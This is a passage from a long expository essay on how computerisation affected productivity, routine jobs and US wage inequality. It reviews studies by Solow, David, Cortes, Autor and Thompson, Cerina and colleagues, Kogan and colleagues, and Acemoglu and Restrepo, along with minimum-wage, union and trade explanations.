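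In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms were buying computers in large numbers, but output per hour in American business had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, much more slowly than in the decades after the Second World War.

The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that electricity had been just as slow. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about 20 more years to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built factories with several storeys to keep the machines near the shafts. At first many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor.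 The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Factory productivity rose quickly in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

Reorganisation can delay the gains for two reasons. It takes time to work out and carry out, and while it is going on it makes productivity look worse. If all 530 of Cabot Bank's remaining clerks took their 80 hours of training, the bank paid for about 42,000 hours, or some 21 years of full-time work, in which nobody processed a cheque. The bank was investing in a better way of working, but conventional accounts record a wage bill and no asset. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, argued that such spending is a large part of what computers cost. In *Beyond Computation*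 they suggested that the capital connected with computers, including this intangible part, may be five or more times what the statistics show. (A later section covers the value that stock markets put on it.)

American productivity growth then roughly doubled, to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Over nine years, growth at 3% raises output per hour by about 30%, compared with 14% at the earlier rate. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that firms with more computers had become more productive well before the national figures improved, and suggested that the revival came partly from earlier intangible investment.

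National productivity and the savings at particular firms have been measured, though imperfectly. The claim that reorganisation caused the delay and later revival in national productivity growth is inferred from case studies and the history of electricity. At least part of both the delay and the revival has a simpler explanation. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel pointed out in 1994 that computers were still too small a share of business equipment to add much to growth, however well firms used them. Part of the later acceleration came from firms that made computers and chips, not from those that bought them. The electricity analogy is hard to test, because if gains can arrive 40 years late, decades without gains would not count against it.

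After 2004 productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year and stayed near that rate until the pandemic. Reorganisation explains this better than a slowdown in computing, because it raises the level of productivity only once, whereas the cost of computation kept falling quickly for another ten years. Cabot's exceptions department handled 38% more work per clerk after its changes, but it could not eliminate the search for paper a second time. If many firms made their largest changes in the same few years, national growth would have risen and then faded much as it did, though nobody has measured how many firms did so.

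## What happened to workers in routine jobs

Routine occupations shrank as a share of employment, as the task model predicts, but their wages did not consistently fall. Lower demand for a kind of work would normally reduce its pay as well as the number of jobs. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, call this a longstanding puzzle and cite six studies that found it. One explanation is that the mix of people in these jobs changed, so average pay held up even though individual workers were worse off. Another is that the jobs themselves changed, since the remaining tasks were sometimes harder than the ones computers took over.

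### Following the same workers

Suppose six clerks in an office earn $20 an hour and four earn $15, so the average is $18. If the four lower-paid clerks lose their jobs and the other six take a 5% pay cut, the average rises to $19, although all ten are worse off.

To avoid this problem, *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) tracked individual American men using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has surveyed the same families since 1968. The figures here come from a draft, *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2012), which uses wages from 1976 to 2007. Cortes classified professional and managerial jobs as abstract, service jobs as manual, and nearly all others, including sales, clerical, craft and machine-operating jobs, as routine. Most of the routine workers in the sample had blue-collar jobs because the sample included only men.

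Cortes broke each man's wage into parts:

ln(wage) = occupation premium in that year + worker's premium in that occupation + other characteristics

Everyone in an occupational group shares the same occupation premium, which can change from year to year. Each worker also has their own premium, which stays fixed while they stay in the group. Changes in the occupation premium therefore show how pay changed for workers who stayed, regardless of who joined or left. Cortes treated the worker's own premium as a measure of ability and ranked routine workers by it.

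The highest-ranked routine workers were the most likely to move up into abstract jobs, and the lowest-ranked were the most likely to move down into manual ones. Before 1991, 10.4% of routine workers moved up over a two-year period and 1.9% moved down, compared with 13.4% and 3.0% afterwards. Even the lowest-ranked fifth moved up more often than they moved down, and Cortes concluded that there had been no large displacement of middle-skill workers into low-skill jobs.

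More than four in five routine workers stayed in routine work over any two-year period, and their pay fell behind that of other workers. Between 1976 and the mid-2000s, the wage premium for routine work fell by 17% relative to manual work, while the premium for abstract work rose by 25%. Higher returns to education explain much of the rise for abstract work, but not the fall for routine work.

Men who moved up saw their pay grow by 6 to 12% more over two years than men who stayed in routine jobs, and by 14 to 16% more over ten. Men who moved down did about 14% worse than stayers over the first two years, but 5 to 12% better over ten. *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes, 2019), a later review, again reported that men who stayed in routine jobs had slower long-run wage growth than even those who left for lower-skill manual work.

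It doesn't follow that a typical machine operator would have gained by becoming a janitor. Of the men who moved down into manual jobs, 62% changed occupational group again within the next eight years. Cortes also found faster long-run wage growth among those who were still in manual jobs at the end, but men who did badly in manual work had more reason to leave it, so those who stayed were probably the more successful ones. The method also assumes that a man's unmeasured skills never change, and that chance alone determines which of two equally able men moves. If a factory worker moves into management after years of evening classes, some of his later pay rise comes from the classes rather than the move.

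These results explain only part of the wage puzzle. They show that pay for routine work did fall, relative to other work, for people who stayed in it. But more than four times as many men moved up as moved down, and those who moved up came disproportionately from the best-paid routine workers. Their departure should have lowered average pay in routine jobs, so something else must have held it up. One possible cause is a shortage of young, low-paid recruits, which studies of entry into routine work did find. Some routine occupations may also have come to need more skill.

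### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Autor and Thompson use *expertise* to mean the training or know-how a task requires. They assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the other way round. They also assume that a job is a bundle of tasks, so a worker must be able to do all the tasks in it that a machine does not. Only people with enough expertise for the hardest remaining task can therefore do the job.

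If software takes over a job's easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones. They produce more, and their pay rises because employers can't hire less qualified people instead. If software takes over the hard tasks, less qualified people can do the remaining work, so more of them enter the occupation, which raises employment and lowers pay.

In the formal version, each worker has a level of expertise e between 0 and 1 and can do a task of difficulty t only if e is at least t. Machines can do every task up to difficulty I, apart from basic ones, such as greeting customers, that require no training but that machines still can't do. An occupation whose hardest task has difficulty φ is open to a worker if

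φ ≤ max(e, I)

A woman with expertise of 0.4 cannot enter an occupation that requires expertise of φ = 0.6 while the level of automation, I, is below 0.6. As automation rises from I = 0.2 to I = 0.5, machines do more of the occupation's work, and the people already in it become more productive and better paid. When it reaches 0.6, machines can do all of the occupation's expert tasks, so anyone can enter, including her, and the wage drops at once to the level of unskilled work. In this model, rising pay does not show that an occupation is safe from automation, because pay rises until the expertise becomes worthless.

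In the model, machines take over the easiest tasks first, but computers did not always follow that order. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose work was largely routine. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost some of the basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that required judgement. Stock clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting, weighing and shelving.

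The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell 31%, from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43. Stock clerks earned more than bookkeeping clerks in 1980 but almost a third less in 2018.

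The example fits the theory, but other things were changing too. Pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter over the same period, so most of the rise in bookkeeping clerks' pay was part of a general increase. The number of bookkeeping clerks might have fallen because each clerk could do more and firms needed only so much bookkeeping, an alternative that Autor and Thompson acknowledge is plausible. A 13% fall in pay seems unlikely to have almost tripled the number of stock clerks by itself, so shops and warehouses probably needed more of them for other reasons.

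### Measuring expertise by counting words

To test the theory on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed to score the difficulty of every task. They reasoned that specialists invent words for things they often discuss, and that outsiders rarely use those words. So a task whose description contains "conduit" probably requires more expertise than one described only in everyday words.

They took word frequencies from a guide for teachers, which draws on 60,000 samples of text that American students read from primary school to college. In simplified form, a word's score is

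100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is the word's frequency, reduced if the word appears in only a few subjects. Each additional ten points means that a word is ten times rarer. "Color" scores 39 and "luminance" 69.5. "Elasticity" and "pernicious" are both uncommon, but "elasticity" counts as more expert because it appears mostly in economics, while "pernicious" turns up in law, medicine and literature.

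Some words that are rare in textbooks, such as "mop", are not difficult, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. They then averaged the word scores within each task and the task scores within each of 303 occupations. The occupational scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely occupations differ. Proofreaders scored 0.41 below the 1980 average and electricians 0.91 above it.

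In 2018, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 36% more. The gap halved when Autor and Thompson took workers' education into account, but remained clear. But the score ranks some occupations badly. Dental assistants scored 2.11 and computer scientists 1.33, though dental assistants earned less than half as much. Among managers, higher-scoring occupations tended to pay less, because official descriptions of senior jobs use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Autor and Thompson expected these faults to matter less when they compared an occupation with its own past, because a description that was vague in both years would not show up as a change.

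That comparison required matching tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with tasks in the 2018 edition of O*NET, though the two almost never use the same wording. Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each task description into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough counterpart in 2018. They classed the remaining 1977 tasks as removed, and 2018 tasks with no 1977 counterpart as added. They set the cutoff for a match by checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

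File clerks show how this method works and where it can go wrong. They placed material in cabinets and drawers in 1977 and in "storage receptacles" in 2018, which the method correctly counts as the same task. But it counts punching data onto cards as a removed task and entering data into a computer as an added one, though these could equally be called the same task on a newer machine. The choice probably matters little here, because the removed tasks raised the file clerks' score by 0.23 and the added ones lowered it by 0.28, nearly cancelling out.

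### Whether expertise explains the wages

Across the 303 occupations, pay and employment moved as the theory predicts. When an occupation's expertise score rose by 0.1 standard deviations more per decade than in similar occupations, its pay grew by about 1.8% more per decade and its employment by about 5% less. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks, at a given level of expertise, had faster growth in both pay and employment. Autor and Thompson infer that adding tasks raises demand for an occupation's workers, while requiring more expertise reduces the supply of people who can do the job.

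These figures are averages, and individual occupations varied widely. After accounting for the broad type of occupation and the number of tasks, changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the remaining differences in wage growth.

Expertise can also change for reasons unrelated to computers, so Autor and Thompson ran a separate test on routine tasks. They had a language model classify all the tasks as abstract, routine or manual, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they checked. Routine tasks made up 50% of tasks in 1977, 66% of those removed by 2018 and 17% of those added. For each occupation, they then calculated how its 1977 expertise score would change if it lost all of its routine tasks. This calculation uses only information from 1977, so later changes to the occupation can't have influenced it.

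Relative to similar occupations, 173 occupations stood to gain expertise and 127 stood to lose it. Relative pay rose in those that stood to gain and fell in those that stood to lose. This is the best evidence for the expertise explanation. It also fits the wage puzzle well, because if losing routine tasks raised pay in some routine occupations and lowered it in others, their average pay could easily show no decline.

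The evidence on employment is weaker. In the test on routine tasks, Autor and Thompson found no clear change in employment in occupations that stood to gain expertise until they left out telephone operators, office-machine operators, textile-machine operators and lathe operators. Employment in all four had fallen dramatically. They justify the omission by saying that their model assumes every occupation keeps some tasks that only people can do. But these four are among the clearest cases of automation in the data. Autor and Thompson also could not calculate a score for typists or bank tellers, because all the tasks listed for those jobs in 1977 were routine. The theory is therefore better at describing occupations that survived automation than at predicting which ones would shrink.

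Autor and Thompson also could not separate changes in the same workers' pay from changes in who did the work. A bookkeeper who was 30 in 1980 was 68 in 2018, so almost none of the people who received the higher pay were those whose tasks had been computerized.

### Fewer people entered routine work

The number of people in an occupation can fall because more leave or because fewer enter. The decline looks the same in a census, but a rise in departures hurts experienced workers, while a drop in entry hurts people looking for their first job or trying to return to work.

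Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, studied how often Americans moved into and out of routine jobs. They found that ageing and rising education explained little of the fall in routine employment. People with the same characteristics had become less likely to make some moves and more likely to make others, and changes among the young mattered most. Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polarization*, summarise two later studies by Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues. The 2017 study mainly emphasised a fall in the hiring of people who were not working, especially the young and less educated. The 2020 study found that this fall contributed more to the decline in routine employment than any rise in the rate at which routine workers stopped working.

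The American surveys are small or follow people only briefly. Cerina and colleagues instead used French administrative records on about 1.9 million workers aged 25 to 64, covering 1984 to 2021. Routine jobs accounted for 69.0% of French employment in 1984, 67.4% in 1993 and 53.0% in 2021, so nearly all of the decline came after 1993. Cerina and colleagues split each year's change in an occupation's share into two parts:

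change in share = net moves from other jobs + excess entry from outside employment

Excess entry is the number of people who join an occupation from non-employment, minus the number who leave it for non-employment, minus the net inflow needed to keep the occupation's share of total employment constant. It is negative when the net inflow is too small to maintain that share. The table gives averages in percentage points of total employment per year.

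| Occupations | Period | Net moves from other jobs | Excess entry | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1984–1993 | +0.58 | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Abstract | 1994–2021 | +0.57 | −0.16 | +0.40 |
| Routine | 1984–1993 | −0.34 | +0.25 | −0.09 |
| Routine | 1994–2021 | −0.44 | −0.09 | −0.52 |
| Manual | 1984–1993 | −0.24 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| Manual | 1994–2021 | −0.13 | +0.25 | +0.12 |

Routine jobs lost workers to abstract jobs at just over half a percentage point a year, and this rate hardly changed after 1994. Newcomers largely replaced these workers before 1994 but not afterwards, when more newcomers started in manual work. The change was greatest in clerical, administrative and supervisory jobs, where excess entry fell from 0.80 points a year to 0.04. If routine jobs had kept attracting newcomers at their earlier relative rate, their share of employment would have fallen by 0.21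 points a year instead of 0.52.

Cerina and colleagues call this a collapse in entry, which fairly describes the net figure but exaggerates what a job-seeker would have noticed. Before 1994, people who entered employment took routine jobs about 3% less often than the size of the routine sector would suggest, and afterwards about 6% less often. Because so many people start and stop work each year, that small difference lowered the routine share by about a third of a percentage point a year, or roughly nine points by 2021.

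The records also showed no general move from routine jobs down to manual ones. In both periods, more people moved from manual to routine jobs than the reverse. This was still true when Cerina and colleagues counted people who had spent time out of work in between, to check whether routine workers were losing their jobs and later returning to manual work such as cleaning. People without a college degree made 76% of the net moves from routine to abstract work.

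The records cover only employees, so a clerk who became a self-employed decorator appears to have stopped working. Cerina and colleagues corrected for this as far as they could, and their main findings held. Their evidence on the cause is more limited, because the change came at about the time that ICT prices fell sharply but also followed a French recession. The effects of the two can't be separated using the timing in one country.

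### Losses in recessions

Jaimovich and Siu, as cited by Cerina and colleagues, found that the United States lost routine jobs mostly in recessions and that the jobs did not return afterwards. They linked this to "jobless recoveries", in which output starts growing again well before employment does. This matches Autor's figures for middle-wage occupations, whose large absolute losses came between 2007 and 2012.

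The pattern in France was similar. The share of all people aged 25 to 64, employed or not, who had routine jobs fell by only 2.8 percentage points from 1984 to 2008. It then fell by about four points by 2015 and stayed near 40% until 2021. As a share of employment, routine jobs declined more steadily, partly because many more women took jobs over these decades, which raised total employment.

Recessions would have hit routine workers even without computers, because factories and building sites lay people off whenever orders fall. But that doesn't explain why employers didn't rehire them afterwards. A firm that can manage with fewer clerks may keep them while business is good, cut their jobs when it has to save money, and then find that it doesn't need them back. That would also fit the fall in the number of people entering routine jobs, since newcomers would have filled some of those vacancies.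 However, neither the failure to rehire nor the fall in entry proves that computers were the reason.

### Experienced workers who lost out

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, found that some people already in exposed jobs lost earnings for years. They compared the text of important American patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They counted a technology as labour-saving if its patent resembled an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting, meaning it should help people do their work, if the patent resembled the nonroutine tasks. They then linked these measures to earnings records from 1978 to 2016, which let them follow people who changed employer or occupation.

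Among workers of the same age with similar past earnings, those with high exposure to labour-saving technology (at the 90th percentile) earned about 2.2 to 2.9% less over the next five years than those with typical exposure. Exposure is measured by how many relevant patents appeared in a worker's line of work. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession. The losses among highly exposed workers were about as large or larger over ten years, and they affected office and factory workers, young and old.

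Average pay in the same jobs fell by only about 0.4%. The two figures cover different periods and are not exactly comparable, but the gap between them is the clearest sign in these studies that averages for an occupation can hide what happens to individual workers.

Employment and total pay rose in jobs exposed to labour-augmenting technology, but people who already held those jobs earned about 1 to 1.7% less over the next five years. New arrivals earned 2.4 to 4.1% more than similar existing workers had been earning. The losses fell on the best paid and on workers over 35, while younger workers lost nothing. Those in the top 5% of earners for their occupation and industry lost 4.6%. Kogan and colleagues infer that experienced workers had skills specific to the old technology, which lost value when a new one arrived. This would explain how computers could make an occupation require more expertise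 and pay better while reducing the earnings of experts already in it.

The results for labour-saving technology are firmer than those for labour-augmenting technology. Companies might develop machines to replace workers whose pay was about to fall anyway, so Kogan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the patents they could predict from earlier breakthroughs in related technologies. The loss from labour-saving technology remained clear, while the average loss from labour-augmenting technology was about the same size as before but no longer distinguishable from chance. The sample of new arrivals was also small, and people who move into a growing field may be unusually able.

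European studies of individual workers have reached different conclusions. Kogan and colleagues report that studies by Humlum and by Bessen and co-authors found losses among production workers, especially older ones. A study by Dauth and co-authors found gains for existing workers and losses for newcomers, which is closer to the French pattern.

### How both findings can be true

For France, Cerina and colleagues count moves between three broad groups of occupations, while for the United States, Kogan and colleagues measure earnings. If a payroll clerk loses her job and finds another routine job at 20% less pay, the American data show a large loss, but the French calculation records no downward move because she is still in the same group. The French calculation also uses net flows, so downward moves don't show up if they are offset by a larger number of upward moves.

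A modest average loss can also consist mostly of large losses to a few people. Suppose that of 100 exposed workers, 97 lose 1% of their earnings and three lose their jobs and half their earnings. The average loss is then about 2.5%, and the three account for 60% of it. The American data look much like this. More than half of the average loss from labour-saving technology came from an increase in the number of people who changed employer and had a large drop in earnings at the same time. Age, education and previous pay did little to predict who they would be. (The next section covers how losses differed between demographic groups.)

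The American losses are also measured relative to similar workers with less exposure. Kogan and colleagues found that new technology raised productivity across an industry, along with the earnings of other workers there, but their main estimates leave out this gain. An exposed worker in a fast-improving industry could therefore do worse than her less exposed colleagues and still be better off than she would have been without the new technology.

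National differences may account for some of the rest. Dismissing an established employee is generally harder in France than in the United States, so French firms may have relied more on hiring fewer people. French workers in routine jobs became less likely to move into non-employment after 1994, which is consistent with this, but so did workers in other occupations.

Most people already in routine jobs had slower pay growth, while a minority lost their jobs and much more income. The effect on people who never got a routine job is harder to measure. Someone who left school in 2000 and started in a shop or a care home might have become a clerk if they had left in 1985, but no record identifies such people, and studies that follow existing workers leave them out. Such studies could also miss early effects of AI, because hiring of young people can fall long before experienced workers start losing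 their jobs.

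## How much of the rise in wage inequality came from automation

The most ambitious estimate of how much automation added to US wage inequality comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*. They sorted American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the country, and compared each group's inflation-adjusted hourly pay in 1980 and 2016. They concluded that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the differences in wage growth between the groups.

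### Measuring the tasks a group lost

No survey records how many of a group's tasks have passed to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred it from where the group worked in 1980, how much routine work it did there, and how far automation later reduced the labour share in those industries. They call the result task displacement. It is the share of a group's tasks, weighted by importance, that passes to machines:

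task displacement of group g = Σ_i ω_gi × (r_gi ÷ r_i) × a_i

Here Σ_i means a sum over all industries, and ω_gi is the share of the group's pay earned in industry i. Within that industry, r_gi is the share of the group's pay that came from routine jobs, and r_i is the same share for all workers, so r_gi ÷ r_i measures how far the group specialised in routine work. a_i is the percentage by which automation reduced the industry's labour share.

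Suppose a group earned 40% of its pay in car manufacturing. Routine jobs provided 60% of that pay, compared with 40% for the industry as a whole, so the group's relative specialisation is 1.5. Automation cut the industry's labour share by 20%, say from 65% to 52%. If the group's other industries did not automate, its task displacement is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20% = 12%.

The formula uses the labour share because when a machine takes over a task, the money once paid in wages for that task goes to the machine's owner. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (2022) derives the formula by assuming that machines can take over only routine tasks and that, within an industry, they take over the same proportion of every group's routine tasks. In the example, routine jobs accounted for 40% of the industry's pay, so a 20% fall in the labour share means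 that machines took over half of the routine work. The group earned 60% of its car-industry pay from routine work and lost half of that, which is 30% of its car-industry pay. Since the car industry provided 40% of the group's total pay, the group lost 12% overall.

An industry's labour share can fall for reasons other than automation, such as higher profit margins. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated how much of each industry's fall could be predicted from its use of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. Across 49 industries, these three technologies explained 45% of the variation in labour-share changes between 1987 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo's preferred measure of task displacement uses only the predicted part of the fall.

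### Which groups fell behind

Real pay fell by 12% in the fifth of groups of workers with the most task displacement and grew by about 26% in the least exposed groups. White men aged 26 to 35 without a high-school degree lost about a quarter of their tasks. Displacement was also high for groups in the middle of the 1980 pay scale, which fits the decline of middle-wage jobs.

An additional 10 percentage points of displacement was associated with about 14% less wage growth, after controlling for sex, education, work in manufacturing and the growth of each group's industries. With these controls, displacement explained 53% of the differences in wage growth between groups. Without them, and with displacement measured using the whole fall in the labour share, it explained 67%.

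Two further checks support the idea that automation was the cause. First, between 1950 and 1980, wages grew about as fast for the groups that would lose many tasks after 1980 as for everyone else. Second, when Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the parts of their measure separately, they found that doing routine work in an industry with a falling labour share predicted lower pay, but neither doing routine work nor working in such an industry did so on its own. A general decline of some industries, or a general loss of demand for routine workers, would not produce that pattern.

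But the check on what caused the labour share to fall is weaker than it looks. Across the 500 groups, the measure that uses only automation is almost interchangeable with the one that uses the whole fall (R² = 0.95), so it is hard to tell from the data whether the fall came from automation or from another cause in the same industries.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute only about 10% of the wage changes to ordinary skill-biased technical change, which makes educated workers more productive without taking tasks from anyone. Comparing this with the effect of automation requires some care, because less educated groups also lost more tasks. When they left task displacement out of their analysis, education alone explained 55% of the wage changes, and college graduates' wages rose 25% relative to those of high-school graduates. When they included it, education explained less than 17% and the graduates'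 relative gain disappeared.

They had a good reason to prefer displacement as an explanation, because it also predicts wages among people with the same education. Still, the share attributed to displacement depends on which other explanations are included. It fell to about 40% when they also allowed groups that were already well paid in 1980 to have different wage trends. When they compared the same demographic group in different regions, displacement still had an effect, but a smaller one. They suggest this is because migration and trade spread the losses across the country.

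All these percentages refer only to gaps between the average wages of groups. If one 40-year-old male graduate earns three times as much as another of the same race, the method does not count the difference. Much of American wage inequality is between people with similar characteristics, so "50 to 70% of the changes in the wage structure" does not mean 50 to 70% of the rise in inequality.

### Effects on the whole economy

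Comparing groups shows who fell behind others, but not whether anyone became poorer, because a gain that everyone shared would leave the differences unchanged. It also doesn't capture how people who lose routine work compete for other jobs and push down pay there. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects, and built a model of the economy that includes both ripple effects and shared gains.

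In the model, automation raises output, which pushes up every group's pay. It also shifts spending between industries, but this has little effect. The direct loss of tasks would by itself account for 94% of the observed wage differences. But displaced workers compete with other groups for jobs, and these ripple effects spread the losses more evenly, reducing the share explained to about 50%. For example, white men aged 26 to 35 who had finished high school would have lost 13.3% of their pay without ripple effects, but lose 5.5% with them. Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 without a high-school diploma would have gained 2.6% without ripple effects, but lose 3.3% with them.

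By this calculation, automation accounts for 80% of the rise in the college premium between 1980 and 2016. It cut the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8% and those of women without one by 2.3%. Yet it raised total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs, by only 3.4% over those 36 years.

Workers can lose a lot while the economy gains this little because a machine may be only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. If a machine does for $14 what a worker did for $20, the worker loses $20 of work and the economy saves $6. In the model, the displaced tasks make up about 10% of national output and automation saves 30% on each, which implies a gain of 3% (0.1 × 0.3), close to the model's full result.

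The 30% saving is an assumption taken from studies of industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to every industry and technology because they had no data on how savings differed. If the average saving were 60%, the same arithmetic would give a productivity gain of about 6%, and fewer groups would have become poorer. The conclusion about whether automation reduced anyone's real pay, or only held it back relative to other people's, therefore depends largely on the assumed saving.

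The economy-wide results also depend on how readily customers and firms switch between products and tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the values for this from other research. Their model assumes that groups compete more closely if they are similar in age and education or work in similar occupations and industries. It leaves out new work and the possibility that people respond to lower pay by getting more education, both of which would have softened the losses. The 50% and 80% figures therefore depend on many more assumptions than the comparison between groups. The model also underpredicts wage growth among highly educated workers at the top of the wage distribution. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that some technologies directly helped people with postgraduate degrees.

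### The minimum wage

The falling real value of the minimum wage probably caused part of the rise in inequality in the 1980s, though Acemoglu and Restrepo did not include it among the rival causes they tested. The federal minimum stayed at the same dollar amount from 1981 until 1990, and its real value fell by about 26% between 1979 and 1988. Low earners fell behind middle earners in the same years. Because of this timing, Card and DiNardo suspected that the minimum wage explained most of the early rise in inequality.

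*The contribution of the minimum wage to US wage inequality* (Autor, Manning and Smith, 2016) reviews two earlier estimates. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) found that the falling minimum wage explained at most 40 to 65% of the growth in the gap between the median wage and the wage at the 10th percentile. Lee (1999) attributed more than all of that growth to the minimum wage. He compared states, because the same federal minimum has a larger effect in a poor state than in a rich one. In 1979, it reached the 28th percentile of women's wages in Mississippi but only the 5th in Alaska.

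Autor, Manning and Smith found a flaw in this kind of comparison, which measures both the minimum wage and low pay relative to a state's median wage. If a small survey happens to overstate the median in one state, both look too low relative to it. Such errors create a link between the two measures even if the minimum wage has no effect on low pay. One warning sign was that the simple version of the calculation also linked the minimum wage to pay near the top, where it should make no difference.

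They avoided the problem by using the legal minimum wage to predict its level relative to the median wage. That required years in which states set different minimums, and few did so before the late 1980s, so they extended the data to 2012. They estimate that the falling minimum explains 30 to 40% of the growth in the gap between middle and bottom wages in the 1980s. With a constant real minimum, the gap would still have grown by 7 to 8 log points among all workers, 11 to 15 among women and about 2 among men.

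Even this lower estimate may be too high. Employers paid the minimum wage or less for no more than a tenth of all hours worked in every year from 1979 to 2012, so the law should not have directly changed the wage at the 10th percentile. It may have had an indirect effect, if employers raised pay just above the minimum to keep a gap between grades. But some minimum-wage workers may have misreported their pay to the survey. With the available data, such errors could explain the whole apparent effect on people above the minimum.

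### Unions and the power of employers

In the Economic Policy Institute's alternative explanation, employers have some power to set pay. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that many people stay in low-paid jobs because changing jobs takes time and can mean new childcare or different health insurance. A firm can therefore employ the same number of people at a range of wages, and unions, minimum wages and low unemployment help determine where in that range pay ends up. In a competitive labour market, by contrast, a firm that paid less than its rivals would soon lose its staff, so wages would fall only if supply or demand changed.

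*Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality* (Mishel and Bivens, 2021) cites a study by Webber that put the elasticity of labour supply to the median American firm at 0.85. If such a firm cut wages by 10%, it would lose only about 8.5% of its workers. Other studies suggest that employers can hold pay 20 to 50% below what workers produce. Employers' power to hold down pay explains a *rise* in inequality only if that power grew or if something that restrained it weakened. Mishel and Bivens argue mainly that the restraints weakened, because the evidence on whether the power itself grew is mixed.

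The fall in long-distance truckers' pay is a good example of a wage change that technology cannot explain. Drivers of heavy trucks in the United States earned an average of $55,500 in 1979 and $44,500 in 2017, both in 2017 dollars. Nobody had automated the driving, but Congress had deregulated the industry and unions had lost much of their membership in it. Bivens and Zipperer point out that employers use electronic recorders in the cab to pay drivers only for time on the move, but a strong union could have used the same records to claim pay for hours spent waiting at a port.

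Mishel and Bivens estimated how much policy affected the typical worker's pay. Between 1979 and 2017, the median worker's hourly pay and benefits rose from $20.48 to $23.15 in 2019 dollars. If they had kept up with productivity, they would have reached $33.10. Pay grew 43 percentage points less than productivity. Mishel and Bivens attribute 55% of this gap to excessive unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and globalisation combined, and another 20% to causes such as subcontracting, weaker overtime rules and contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

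These totals come from adding up separate estimates, but the causes overlap. If imports close a unionised factory, the same loss of pay can count under both globalisation and weaker unions. The calculation also assumes that automation had no effect after 1995, which is hard to justify. Mishel and Bivens base this assumption on slower growth in demand for graduates and the end of clear job polarisation. But demand for graduates was still growing, and automation can harm some workers without speeding up that growth.

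Bivens and Zipperer add that US employment has shifted between occupations more slowly since 1980. In each decade from 1940 to 1980, about 12 to 13% of all employment moved from shrinking occupations to growing ones. That share fell to about 9% a decade in the 1980s and 1990s, and about 6% a decade after 2000. This is good evidence against the idea that technology was transforming the labour market faster than ever. It is not evidence against task displacement within occupations, where a clerk keeps the same job title but loses bargaining power because software can do half the work.

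Acemoglu and Restrepo found that a given amount of task displacement went with a similar loss of pay in 1980–2000 and 2000–2016. This is hard to reconcile with displacement having no effect in the later period, though it does not show that machines took over tasks as fast as before. They also found that, after accounting for task displacement, workers in industries where union membership fell most did no worse than others. But because this test compares industries, it would miss any effect unions had on pay everywhere, for example if non-union employers had raised wages to keep unions out.

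The institute's most persuasive evidence comes from periods of low unemployment. In the late 1990s, most workers' pay grew well even as firms quickly adopted the internet. Between 2021 and 2023, employers struggled to hire and the college premium fell, according to a study by Autor, Dube and McGrew that Bivens and Zipperer cite. Technology did not reverse in two years, so the balance between employers and job-seekers must itself affect relative pay.

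### Chinese imports and offshoring

Foreign competition reached American factories at roughly the same time as computers, and many economists have treated the two as parts of one change. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015) separated them by comparing the same 722 commuting zones that Autor and Dorn had used. It again measured each zone's exposure to computers by its share of routine jobs, and it measured exposure to trade by dividing the growth of Chinese imports among zones according to each zone's industries.

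Imports from China rose from less than 0.2% of American spending on goods in 1987 to 4.8% in 2007. In Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing centre, competing imports grew by $2,330 per worker between 1991 and 2000 and by another $3,490 by 2007. In New Orleans, they grew by only $170 and $490 over the same periods. American demand could also have drawn in imports, so "The China Syndrome" used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China's rising productivity and lower trade barriers.

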